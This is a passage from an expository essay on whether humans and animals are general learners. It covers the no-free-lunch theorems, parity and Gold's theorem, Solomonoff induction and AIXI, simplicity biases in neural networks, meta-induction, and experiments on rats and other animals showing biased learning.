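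The favoured set could be very broad. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that programs of limited length can compute only a finite number of rules. If the limit is ten million bits, or a little over a megabyte, about 690 million examples are enough for the 99 percent guarantee. At one example per second, 16 hours a day, that would take 33 years. In principle, then, a single lifetime supplies enough examples to learn any yes/no rule that a one-megabyte program can compute. Finding the program is hard, though, because there are more than 2^10,000,000 candidates to check against the examples.

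### Rules that are hard to find

Parity rules show how large the gap can be between having enough examples to determine a rule and finding that rule. A parity rule uses some of the features and outputs yes when an odd number of them are present. With 100 features there are 2^100 such rules, and 110 random examples are enough to identify the right one with a probability above 99.9 percent. A computer can then find it in a fraction of a second by treating each example as an equation and eliminating the unknowns one by one, as in school algebra.

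However, looking for telltale features will not help a learner. In *Trading Spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1993) observe that when a parity rule uses every feature, each feature goes with a yes exactly half the time, and so does every combination that leaves a feature out. They report that when neural networks of the time were trained on 12 of the 16 cases of a four-feature parity rule, they typically learned those 12 quickly but failed on the other four.

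Clark and Thornton think the learner needs to describe the inputs differently. In one of their examples, each input is a pair of small numbers, and the answer is 1 exactly when they differ by one. Neither number alone predicts the answer well, but a learner who thinks of subtracting them solves the problem immediately. One who doesn't has to search through endless possible redescriptions. They argue that any learner without built-in knowledge of the subject will face this difficulty. The algebraic method is consistent with their argument, since it works only because its designer assumed that the rule was a parity rule.

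Noise makes the rule much harder to find. Suppose there are 1,000 features and a random 10 percent of the answers are wrong. About 5,000 examples still identify the rule with near certainty, because the right set of features agrees with about 90 percent of the answers and every other set agrees with about half. But the algebra fails if even one equation is wrong, and the chance of picking 1,000 examples without an error is less than 1 in 10^45. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the rule, or has proved that none exists, and some encryption schemes rely on this difficulty.

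No known machine can learn noisy parity either, so human failure at it can't show that humans are unusually specialised. A computer easily learns parity without noise, so if people fail at that after long practice, their failure could show that they are.

### Learning from correct examples only

Children learning to talk hear mostly correct sentences, and adults seldom tell them which sentences would be wrong. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold imagined a learner who hears an endless stream of correct sentences that eventually includes every sentence of the language. The learner guesses the language after each sentence and succeeds by settling on the right guess for good. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

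A language with one word shows why. Suppose each speaker either has a maximum number of times they will say "ha" in a row or has no maximum. If the longest phrase so far has five repetitions, a cautious learner guesses that the maximum is five. But if the speaker has no maximum, a learner who always guesses this way will keep raising its guess and never reach the right answer. If the learner instead decides at some point that there is no maximum, it may be wrong, because the longest phrase so far may be the speaker's maximum, and nothing the speaker says later will reveal the mistake. A teacher could correct the learner by giving examples of wrong phrases, and Gold showed that learners who get examples of both correct and wrong phrases can succeed on much larger collections of languages.

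Some linguists have taken Gold's theorem as evidence that children are born expecting only certain kinds of language. Gold considered this explanation, but he also suggested that children might receive corrections that nobody had recognised as such. His standard of success is also very strict. The learner must identify every language in the collection exactly, whatever order the speaker chooses for the sentences. A child who treats what she hears as a typical sample can learn from what is missing. If she has heard thousands of phrases of up to five repetitions and none of six, she has good reason to think that five is the maximum. Even if children do need to restrict the languages they consider, the theorem doesn't imply that the restriction is specific to language. It could come from a general preference for some kinds of pattern.

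### What the theorems establish about people

Long before Wolpert's theorems, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no bias can't go beyond the cases it has already seen. He didn't regard bias as a defect, and he listed knowledge of the subject and a preference for simplicity among its legitimate sources.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this lesson but reject Wolpert's stronger claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent. They point out that giving every rule equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms then perform equally well. Wolpert argued in defence that unequal weights could just as easily favour one algorithm as another, so anyone who recommends an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must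 likewise justify equal weights. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to all possible learning problems.

In 2020, Wolpert described the equal weights as a tool for proving other results and denied that they were a claim about the world. In his view, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. This leaves little to dispute when judging human learners, because both sides agree that a learner does well when its assumptions suit its problems.

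Sterkenburg and Grünwald also distinguish two ways of describing a learner. A data-only learner draws conclusions from observations alone, and the theorems show that every such learner fails at some task where another would succeed. But many standard algorithms also need a model, such as a hypothesis class, which the user chooses for each application. An algorithm that picks the best-fitting rule from a given class therefore has no fixed range of tasks. With enough examples, it does nearly as well as the best rule in that class, provided the class is not too complex.

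People seem to work in a similar way, since they bring different assumptions to fruit and to chess, but the theorems still apply to them. Even if someone picked up her assumptions about chess from earlier experience, that learning is part of how she turns a lifetime of observations into conclusions, and the theorems apply to the whole process. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that the theorems may not apply if everyday reasoning follows no well-defined procedure. This exception looks small, because the pairing argument works for anyone whose guesses carry no information about the unseen cases, however informally she arrives at them.

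The distinction weakens step 3 of the argument against human generality, the claim that biology fixes which tasks a person can learn. A person must start with some bias before any experience, but the assumptions an adult brings to a new problem may be largely learned. The theorems don't limit how far these assumptions can differ from the ones the person was born with, except that they can't suit every possible rule.

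The most common mistake about the theorems is to infer that all learners are equally good in practice. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, says that people often cite Wolpert's paper without having read it and use it to support the wrong conclusion. According to the post, the paper's message is roughly that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the 1996 paper, in which Wolpert denied claiming that all algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world".

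Averaged over all rules, a person, a roundworm and a tossed coin all predict unseen cases correctly half the time. Since this average doesn't distinguish a person from a coin, it gives no reason to conclude that people can learn only a narrow range of the tasks they meet.

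## Whether the world sets arbitrary tasks

After seeing a million 1s in a row, nearly everyone would bet on another 1. If all sequences are equally likely, however, 0 is just as good a guess, because half of the sequences that start this way continue with a 0. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to show how severe it is to assume that all sequences are equally likely.

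The strongest reply to the counting argument builds on that bet. Only the tasks that come up in our universe matter to people, and Goldblum and colleagues remark that nobody minds if a learner fails at problems nobody wants to solve. If the tasks that matter have structure, a learner that favours structured rules may do well on nearly all of them, even if they make up a tiny share of the functions LeCun counted.

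Structure can make a task much smaller. A table that lists the answer for every combination of 100 yes/no features has 2^100 lines, or about 1.3 × 10^30. But if each feature and each pair of features adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the answer is yes when the total is above zero, then 5,051 numbers determine the whole table: 100 for the features, 4,950 for the pairs and one for the starting total. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) relays the suggestion that the problems people care about usually have a compact mathematical form, that this is a general property of our universe, and that it explains why neural networks can generalise.

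### Hume and Goodman

Nobody can prove that the universe will stay structured. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience can't justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The assumption has worked so far, but treating that as a reason to keep trusting it already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Schurz says in *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* that the no-free-lunch theorem can be regarded as a mathematical proof of Hume's scepticism.

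Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first dug up in 2101. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) explains that induction can't justify the choice of respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past.

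A preference for simple rules depends on the language in which the learner describes them. To an English speaker, "green" is simpler than "grue" (green before 2100, blue afterwards). But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2100, green afterwards) would have to define "green" as "grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards", and would find "green" the awkward word.

These problems give LeCun's side of the dispute no advantage, because anyone who cites studies of the visual cortex to show that humans are specialised also assumes that brains will go on working as they did in the laboratory. But the problems do limit what the reply can claim, since it depends on an assumption about the world that mathematics can't prove.

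### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that favours simple explanations without excluding any computable one. It receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it.

1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Its programs are strings of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. This computer is the reference machine.
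2. Give each program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin ℓ times. A ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024.
3. Discard every program whose output doesn't begin with the bits seen so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and do the same for those that print a 0. The two shares are the predicted probabilities.
5. When the next bit arrives, go back to step 3.

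Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only three programs fit. A five-bit program repeats 01 forever, while an eight-bit and a nine-bit program both print a 1 next. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 16/19, or 84 percent. If the next digit is 0, that rules out both longer programs.

To see why this works so well, suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the whole sequence. It starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000) and never drops out. Whenever the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, so the correct program's share at least doubles. A share can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the same bound of at most K errors, where K is the Kolmogorov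 complexity of the sequence.

The method also covers environments that involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Here the guarantee limits the total squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of a 1, added up over all steps. The expected total is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), where K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, or about 347 for a 1,000-bit environment. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large, plus a constant, because it adds up the errors for both symbols.

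Because the total is 347 over infinitely many steps, the errors must shrink towards zero. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can expect to be off by that much at most about 35,000 times.

The bound depends on the length of the program, not on the number of possible functions. If a one-megabyte program (about ten million bits) generates everything a learner sees, the predictor makes at most ten million mistakes. Someone who made one mistake per second for 16 hours a day would make them all in less than six months, although the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes come. A patternless sequence has no program much shorter than itself, so the bound allows a mistake on every bit, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

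Patterns are harder to learn when they are mixed with noise, as they are in real experience. In a sequence where every random bit appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11, nobody can predict the first bit of each pair, but the second is always a copy. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report an earlier proof that the predictor's errors on the copied bits tend to zero. However, their bound on the total squared error for such patterns grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, instead of in proportion to it, so even an ideal predictor could take a very long time to learn a short rule mixed with noise. They obtain a much better, polynomial bound for patterns that classify inputs and that a program can compute within a fixed time limit.

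### AIXI

Learners have to act as well as predict. Legg and Hutter's measure in *Universal Intelligence* applies the same kind of weights, 2^(−K(μ)), to agents' rewards, and AIXI gets the highest score.

At every step, AIXI considers every possible plan for responding to what it might see and calculates each plan's weighted average reward across the environments that fit its history. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and starts again.

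A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action after any history. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but generally not those of other policies.

### What the ideal costs

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that better programming couldn't fix this. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Given a copy of any program that predicts the next bit, an adversary can always choose a bit to which the program gives a probability of one half or less. The adversary is also following a program, so the resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

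So no program learns every computable sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. This strengthens step 5 of the argument against general learners, the claim that a universal learner is impossible. A lookup table can still meet Hassabis's in-principle standard for tasks with finitely many inputs, but no program can meet it for endless sequences. However, the sequence that defeats a learner is constructed for that learner, by an adversary program that contains a copy of it. If describing a brain takes on the order of 10^15 bits, a person is unlikely to come across the sequence that defeats their brain.

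Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. A program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right prediction, but it can't compute how close they are. Sterkenburg points out that a user must stop at some point and act on the current approximation. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies again.

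The predictor also needs a lot of time. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) recommends approximating it with Leonid Levin's method, which runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. Each extra bit halves a program's share, so a 100-bit program gets about one step in every 10^30. On a machine that carries out 10^18 steps per second, that program's first step would come after about 40,000 years.

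A world with short rules can still be very hard to learn. Encryption software is a short program, and with a short key it turns ordinary text into bits that look patternless to anyone without the key. By Kolmogorov's measure those bits are simple. The reply to the counting argument therefore requires both that the world is simple and that a learner can find its patterns in the time it has.

Goodman's difficulty arises again in the choice of reference machine. Any universal computer can run another's programs given a translator, so the complexity of a sequence on two machines differs by at most the length of a translator. If the translator takes 300 bits, switching machines adds at most 300 to the limit on mistakes. That is trivial for an endless sequence, but Sterkenburg stresses that translators can be any length. On a machine with a built-in command for "grue", the grue rule is shorter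 than the green one. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor on some machine, so the advice to approximate that predictor rules out no computable method.

A bad choice of machine can be ruinous for AIXI. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and construct weights that make AIXI stick to it. They give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward for doing so. It never discovers that the true environment has no such penalty, because it would have to deviate to find out. Likewise, a papaya-eater who is sure that green papayas are deadly will never taste one and learn otherwise.

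In one example, the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI follows the policy, which gets only every third bit right, so it does worse than it would by tossing a coin.

Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine may not exclude such machines. If the small reward is a thousandth of the maximum, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

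Their results also undermine the measure of intelligence, since it too depends on a reference machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Deep Blue's low score in Legg and Hutter's ranking therefore depends on the choice of machine. The measure is also hard to apply because programs can only approach its value gradually, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

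Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy meets it. Any two different policies act differently after some history. Some environment leads to that history and then gives full reward forever for the first policy's action and none for the second's. The second policy does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as the first in every environment.

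This resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, but here the environments are all computable. Restricting tasks to computable ones is therefore not enough to rank learners. The ranking depends on the weights, which depend on the choice of machine.

According to Leike and Hutter, one standard of optimality still holds on any reference machine. An agent that explores more than AIXI can bring its average performance arbitrarily close to the best possible, but it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where even the best policy would earn little reward.

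An agent can therefore prefer simple explanations, by its own measure of simplicity, and still fail at easy tasks for its entire life, though this doesn't show that people have a bad bias.

### Whether real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the answers in real datasets look as if they came from a rule picked at random from all possible rules. If they did, no program could record them in much less space than a plain list. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the answers, then used the predictions to compress them. An answer that a network correctly predicts with 90 percent confidence takes about 0.15 bits to record, while a surprising one takes many. Even including the compressed network and the decoding software, the total was well below the size of a plain list for collections of small photographs and for most of the tables they tried, which covered subjects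 such as airline delays.

They then gave the tables to networks built for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned each column of a table into a pixel, so neighbours had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well. This resembles LeCun's thought experiment about an infant with a scrambled optic nerve. The networks learned even though their wiring suited a different kind of data, although classifying the rows of a table is much easier than seeing.

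Language models showed a similar preference. The researchers generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 may have learned this from its training text, but the smaller GPT-2 also produced repetitive strings of 0s and 1s far more often than complicated ones, even with random settings in place of trained ones. Training strengthened this preference.

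This is good evidence that the tasks in the datasets are far from arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people chose the datasets and often the categories. Cats and trucks, for example, are categories people already found natural. Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about circular definitions of generality partly applies here too. But by the practical standard, the tasks people set themselves are a large part of what matters.

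The match between networks and simple tasks is also incomplete. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. Transformers therefore can't run many short programs that would generalise well, and they fail at some simple problems in which a procedure has to call itself.

Later work has extended the finding and questioned what it explains. In a 2025 study discussed by Sterkenburg, Mingard and colleagues gave a network random settings and looked at which Boolean function it computed. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression method. An unbiased network would produce every function equally often. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's connection strengths small, a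 common training practice, also strongly favours functions with short programs.

Sterkenburg finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to them. A network's tendency toward simplicity, as measured by one compression method, is one particular bias, and researchers still need to find out which kinds of data it suits.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) takes the criticism further. It starts from an experiment in which networks learned to match images with random labels almost perfectly. Networks that flexible have too many rules available for the usual guarantees to apply, yet they predict new cases well when the labels are real. A popular explanation is that they choose the simplest rule that fits, but according to the paper, no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule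 with its accuracy on new cases. The known theorems concern the size or flexibility of the whole class of rules.

Their point applies to the earlier papaya calculation, which used only the number of conjunctions to show that about 4,000 examples were enough. If the learner replaced the conjunctions with the same number of rules picked at random from all functions, 4,000 examples would still be enough, provided the true rule was among them. Conjunctions are the better choice only if the true rule for papayas is more likely to be a conjunction than one of the randomly picked rules.

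Calling a bias "simple" therefore doesn't show that it fits the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly criticizes Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, calling the word "simplicity" vague and adding that there is scientific reason to think simplicity and complexity coexist in nature and society. This criticism doesn't undermine Goldblum and colleagues' measurements, because compression tests whether data have a particular kind of structure. But it means the reply to the counting argument is an empirical claim that has to be checked for each kind of task.

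### Learning which method to trust

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to justify learning from experience without assuming that the world is simple. His method, meta-induction, tracks how well other methods have predicted and follows the successful ones. Thorn and Psillos (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, trace it to Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed but hoped to show that it will succeed if any method does.

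Sterkenburg gives a precise result of the kind this approach relies on. Suppose 1,024 methods each give a probability for every next bit, and a learner starts by giving them equal weight. After each bit, the learner multiplies each method's weight by the probability that method gave to the actual outcome, then predicts the next bit using the weighted average of the methods' predictions. If we score each prediction by its surprise, the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of the actual outcome, the learner's total exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits on every sequence. On a patternless sequence, the best method will usually do badly, and the learner will do about as badly.

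In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) replied that his theorems aren't limited to the case where all possibilities are equally likely, and repeated that unequal weights could just as easily favour one method as another. He accepted that meta-induction has an advantage, but called it one of many "free lunches", all of which come from correlations between the errors of different methods. He also objected to Schurz's preference for giving equal probability to every proportion of 1s instead of to every sequence, and said that thousands of physics experiments contradict this assumption.

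Schurz wrote in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction doesn't depend on any particular assignment of probabilities. In *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), he maintained that the no-free-lunch theorem implicitly depends on a uniform assignment.

Schurz seems right that a guarantee for every sequence needs no probabilities. But the guarantee is only relative to the methods in the learner's collection, so it doesn't ensure good performance if all of them are poor. It bears on the dispute about people because it shows how a learner could combine many narrow methods into something broad with little loss in performance. In a related calculation, Goldblum and colleagues find that if a model is chosen from 100 million by testing them on 20,000 examples, there is a more than 99 percent chance that its error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage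 points of its error in the test.

### Universal, or specialised to simple worlds?

Goldblum and colleagues' work supports the view that a learner that prefers simplicity can be as close to universal as any learner can get. They recommend learners that can represent a very wide range of rules and mildly prefer the simple ones. Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case, since it gives some weight to every computable environment and makes a limited total error in each. It learns complicated tasks slowly, but part of that slowness is unavoidable, because a learner that seems to pick up a patternless table from a few examples must have had most of the table built in.

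Sterkenburg defends the opposite reading. He argues that every learner that can be run has a restrictive bias, which helps in some circumstances and hurts in others. Solomonoff's predictor avoids Putnam's argument only because it cannot be run, and it still assumes that a program could generate the world. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". How simple something is also depends on the choice of reference machine. On this reading, a learner with a simplicity bias is a specialist that happens to suit this world.

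Sterkenburg's reading describes any real learner more accurately, but it does little to support the argument against human generality. A specialist in structured tasks could still learn chess, plumbing and linear algebra. As many as 10^301 rules may have programs of 1,000 bits or less. A brain could store about a trillion programs of 1,000 bits each, and a person taking in 10 bits per second could take in about 30 million of them in a century. So nobody can learn all the simple rules. A person does have enough storage and time to learn whichever one she needs, but finding it would be the obstacle.

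The size of the space of functions is therefore no good reason to call people narrow learners, but the fact that the world is structured doesn't show that they are broad ones. One creature might favour any rule that a short program can express, while another favours only such rules about familiar things like food, faces and animal tracks. Both would have done well on the savannah, and they would differ only on short rules unlike anything their ancestors met.

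## Testing whether animals can learn arbitrary things

The rules "a flash of light comes before illness" and "a sweet taste comes before illness" are equally short. Each takes a few bits to store and a few examples to identify, so the limits on memory and data that rule out learning patternless tables don't explain why one would be harder to learn. If an animal learns one easily and the other hardly at all, the difference must come from the animal's bias.

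For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists who studied animal learning assumed equipotentiality, the idea that an animal can link any cue or action with any outcome equally easily. Ivan Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at signals for food, held that any natural event could become a signal. The assumption made research convenient because psychologists expected to discover universal principles of learning from any standard set-up, such as rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking at keys (Domjan, 2015, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*). Edward Thorndike, a pioneer of the field, had been more cautious. According to *decline of old assumptions*, an online page about the history of learning research, he thought that trial and error worked fastest when an animal was motivated, paid attention to the relevant cues and was prepared to learn, but his contemporaries ignored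 these conditions.

Evidence against equipotentiality doesn't by itself show that an animal is a narrow learner. The animal might find some links between cues and outcomes harder to learn than others but still learn them all with practice. Conversely, an animal that finds every link between one cue and one outcome equally easy to learn might still fail to learn any rule that combines two cues.

### Crossing two cues with two outcomes

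If rats fail to link a light with illness, they may not have noticed the light, or the illness may have been too mild to bother them. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter needs to test two cues with two outcomes, in all four combinations. If the rats link the light with the other outcome, they evidently notice it, and if they link the other cue with illness, the illness is evidently severe enough to bother them. Any remaining failure must come from the combination of light and illness.

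John Garcia arrived at this design through research on radiation. Domjan recounts that Garcia and his colleagues were looking for effects of low doses on rats and found little except that the rats drank less. They drank less only in the radiation chamber, where the water bottles were plastic, while those in the home cages were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. When his team flavoured the water with saccharin, the rats in the chamber drank far less of it.

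*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) describes an experiment that paired each of two kinds of cue with each of two kinds of consequence. Rats drank saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste alone, and the light and noise without the taste.

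| Cue | Rats that had become ill | Rats that had received shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Strong avoidance | Little or none |
| Light and noise | Little or none | Strong avoidance |

People often cite this result as evidence of something special about taste and illness. Domjan points out that the table is symmetrical, so it is equally good evidence of something special about lights, noises and pain.

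Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought the experiment had too many treatments and others too few. His team repeated it with food pellets instead of water, using the pellets' size and flavour as cues. *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) reported the same pattern. Rats ate less after flavour was paired with illness or size with pain, but not after flavour was paired with pain or size with illness.

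### Ruling out other explanations

Neither experiment had a control group. A shock might make a rat jumpy about lights and noises, and illness might make it wary of tastes, even if the rat hadn't learned to link them. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland raised this possibility in 1976, and Domjan and his student Van Miller found that the effect was real but brief. Recently shocked rats avoided whichever light or noise was new to them, but not if the shock had come five minutes earlier. Rats that had received lithium 35 minutes earlier avoided a new taste, but after six hours the effect had gone.

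Miller and Domjan therefore designed an experiment in which such effects couldn't explain the results. Each rat had one trial, in which either a light or the taste of saccharin came before lithium, a shock or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, the rats that had received a shock got lithium, and the rats that had received lithium got a shock. By the test four days later, all of these rats had experienced both outcomes and differed only in which one had followed the cue. They almost completely avoided the light if it had come before the shock and the taste if it had come before the illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the taste with the shock.

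Drinking might be a poor measure of what a rat has learned about a noise, so Miller also looked at other behaviour. He delivered saccharin into the rats' mouths through a tube. Rats that had linked it with illness gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins, while rats that had linked a noise with shock froze when they heard it. Pairing saccharin with shock, or a noise with illness, produced neither reaction.

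But adult rats may have learned from thousands of meals that stomach trouble follows tastes more often than it follows lights. Domjan and his colleagues tested this with newborn rats. Five-day-old rats' eyes and ears are still closed, so the experimenters used the feel of smooth cardboard in place of light and noise. The pups avoided a taste after illness and cardboard after a shock, but they did not avoid a taste after a shock or cardboard after illness. One-day-old pups gave similar results. Learning before birth could still explain these results, but Domjan considers a strong genetic basis more plausible.

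Step 3 of the argument against general learners requires this kind of evidence. A rat's biology makes one short rule much easier to learn than another, and the bias appears before the rat has had much chance to learn it. The bias also suits the rat's circumstances, since spoiled food has a taste but doesn't usually come with a flash of light.

The evidence is less extensive than its fame suggests. Domjan counts about 3,000 published reports on taste aversion but fewer than a dozen studies of the full crossed design. He mentions that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, though under very different conditions. Using a single trial is the right way to rule out jumpiness as an explanation, but it can't show what a rat would learn over a thousand trials.

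### Actions that instinct disrupts

Equipotentiality covers actions as well as cues, and some of the earliest evidence against it came from commercial animal training. Keller and Marian Breland studied with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, then started a company that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television. They trained over 6,000 animals from 38 species with great success. But *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) also describes a series of failures that their behaviourist training had not led them to expect.

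Keller and Marian Breland tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box, as if saving money. It learned to pick up one coin but was reluctant to let go of it. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and it did this more over time even though it earned no food for it. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, eagerly at first. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

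The raccoons' and pigs' trained actions gave way to the ones their species use to get food. Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may remove the shell of a crayfish, and pigs root for food.

The pigs had learned the task, though, and performed it well for weeks. Their later failure shows that instinct can override a learned action, not that they were unable to learn it. About 20 percent of the chickens that the Brelands trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor, but most mastered the task quickly. Because these were trainers' reports rather than controlled experiments, they don't show how often drift occurs among all the tricks the company taught.

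Robert Bolles found a clearer limit in how animals learn to avoid danger. He argued in 1970 that a frightened animal falls back on its species' defensive reactions, such as freezing and fleeing, and quickly learns to avoid harm only by using one of them. Rats soon learn to run from a place where they are shocked, but many learn slowly or not at all to press a lever that would prevent the same shocks. They readily press levers for food, so the action itself isn't too hard for them. Bolles thought this made sense because a wild animal that needed repeated attempts to learn how to escape a predator would not survive them.

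Later experiments fit his account. In one, animals had to jump a hurdle to escape a frightening signal. Those punished for staying still on a single early trial did better than the others, which suggests that freezing had been interfering with jumping. Other researchers studied rats from strains bred for good or poor avoidance in a two-sided box. They concluded that performance depended most on whether a rat's main defensive reaction was compatible with the task.

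Sara Shettleworth found similar differences when the outcome was food. In the 1970s, she rewarded hungry hamsters for one of several natural actions. Digging, scrabbling at the walls and rearing up became much more frequent, but face-washing, scratching and scent-marking changed little. In *Behavioral adaptation to fixed-interval and fixed-time food delivery in golden hamsters* (1977), Anderson and Shettleworth gave hamsters food every 30 seconds, either for pressing a lever or for nothing. Behaviour settled into the same two classes. Some actions became steadily more likely as the next food approached, and others peaked earlier in the interval. Expecting food seems to encourage some actions and suppress others, whatever the experimenter is rewarding.

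### Seligman's scale and the reply from general laws

One evening in 1966, the psychologist Martin Seligman ate steak with sauce béarnaise and about six hours later began to vomit. Seligman (1980) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the sauce tasted foul to him from then on. He found out that a stomach flu was going around, but knowing that the sauce hadn't made him sick didn't make it taste better. He did not come to dislike the steak or the white plates.

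Seligman proposed in 1970 that links between events lie on a scale of how much experience an animal needs to learn them. An animal learns *prepared* links very quickly, sometimes in one trial. It learns *unprepared* links after a moderate number of trials, as in most laboratory conditioning. It learns *contraprepared* links only after many trials, or never. A rat is prepared to link taste with illness and apparently contraprepared to link light with illness.

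Many learning theorists resisted the idea. Others replied that the differences could be a matter of degree, with the same laws of learning operating at different speeds. Alexandra Logue took this view of taste aversions in a 1979 review. We can see what the reply has to concede by putting it into an equation. In the best-known model of conditioning, which Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the strength V of a link moves towards its maximum λ each time a cue comes before an outcome. With only one cue present,

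change in V = α × β × (λ − V),

where α depends on the cue and β on the outcome. To explain why rats link taste with illness faster than they link light with illness, α must be larger for taste than for light. To explain why they link light with shock faster than taste with shock, α must be larger for light than for taste. Both can't be true, so the equation survives only if each combination of cue and outcome has its own rate.

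The law is still general after that change, but much of the animal's ability to learn depends on a table of rates. For 1,000 cues and 100 outcomes, the original equation needs 1,100 numbers, while the revised one needs 100,000. The experiments on newborn rats suggest that at least some of these rates are inherited.

A rat that seems unable to link light with illness may just be learning the link very slowly. Suppose each trial closes half the remaining gap to a full-strength link between taste and illness, but only 1 percent of the gap for light and illness. The taste link would reach three-quarters of its full strength in two trials, while the light link would take 138. After one trial, the light link would be too weak for an experimenter to notice. On this account, a rat can in principle learn any link between a cue and an outcome, but because few rats would survive 138 poisonings, it will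 miss many of these links in practice.

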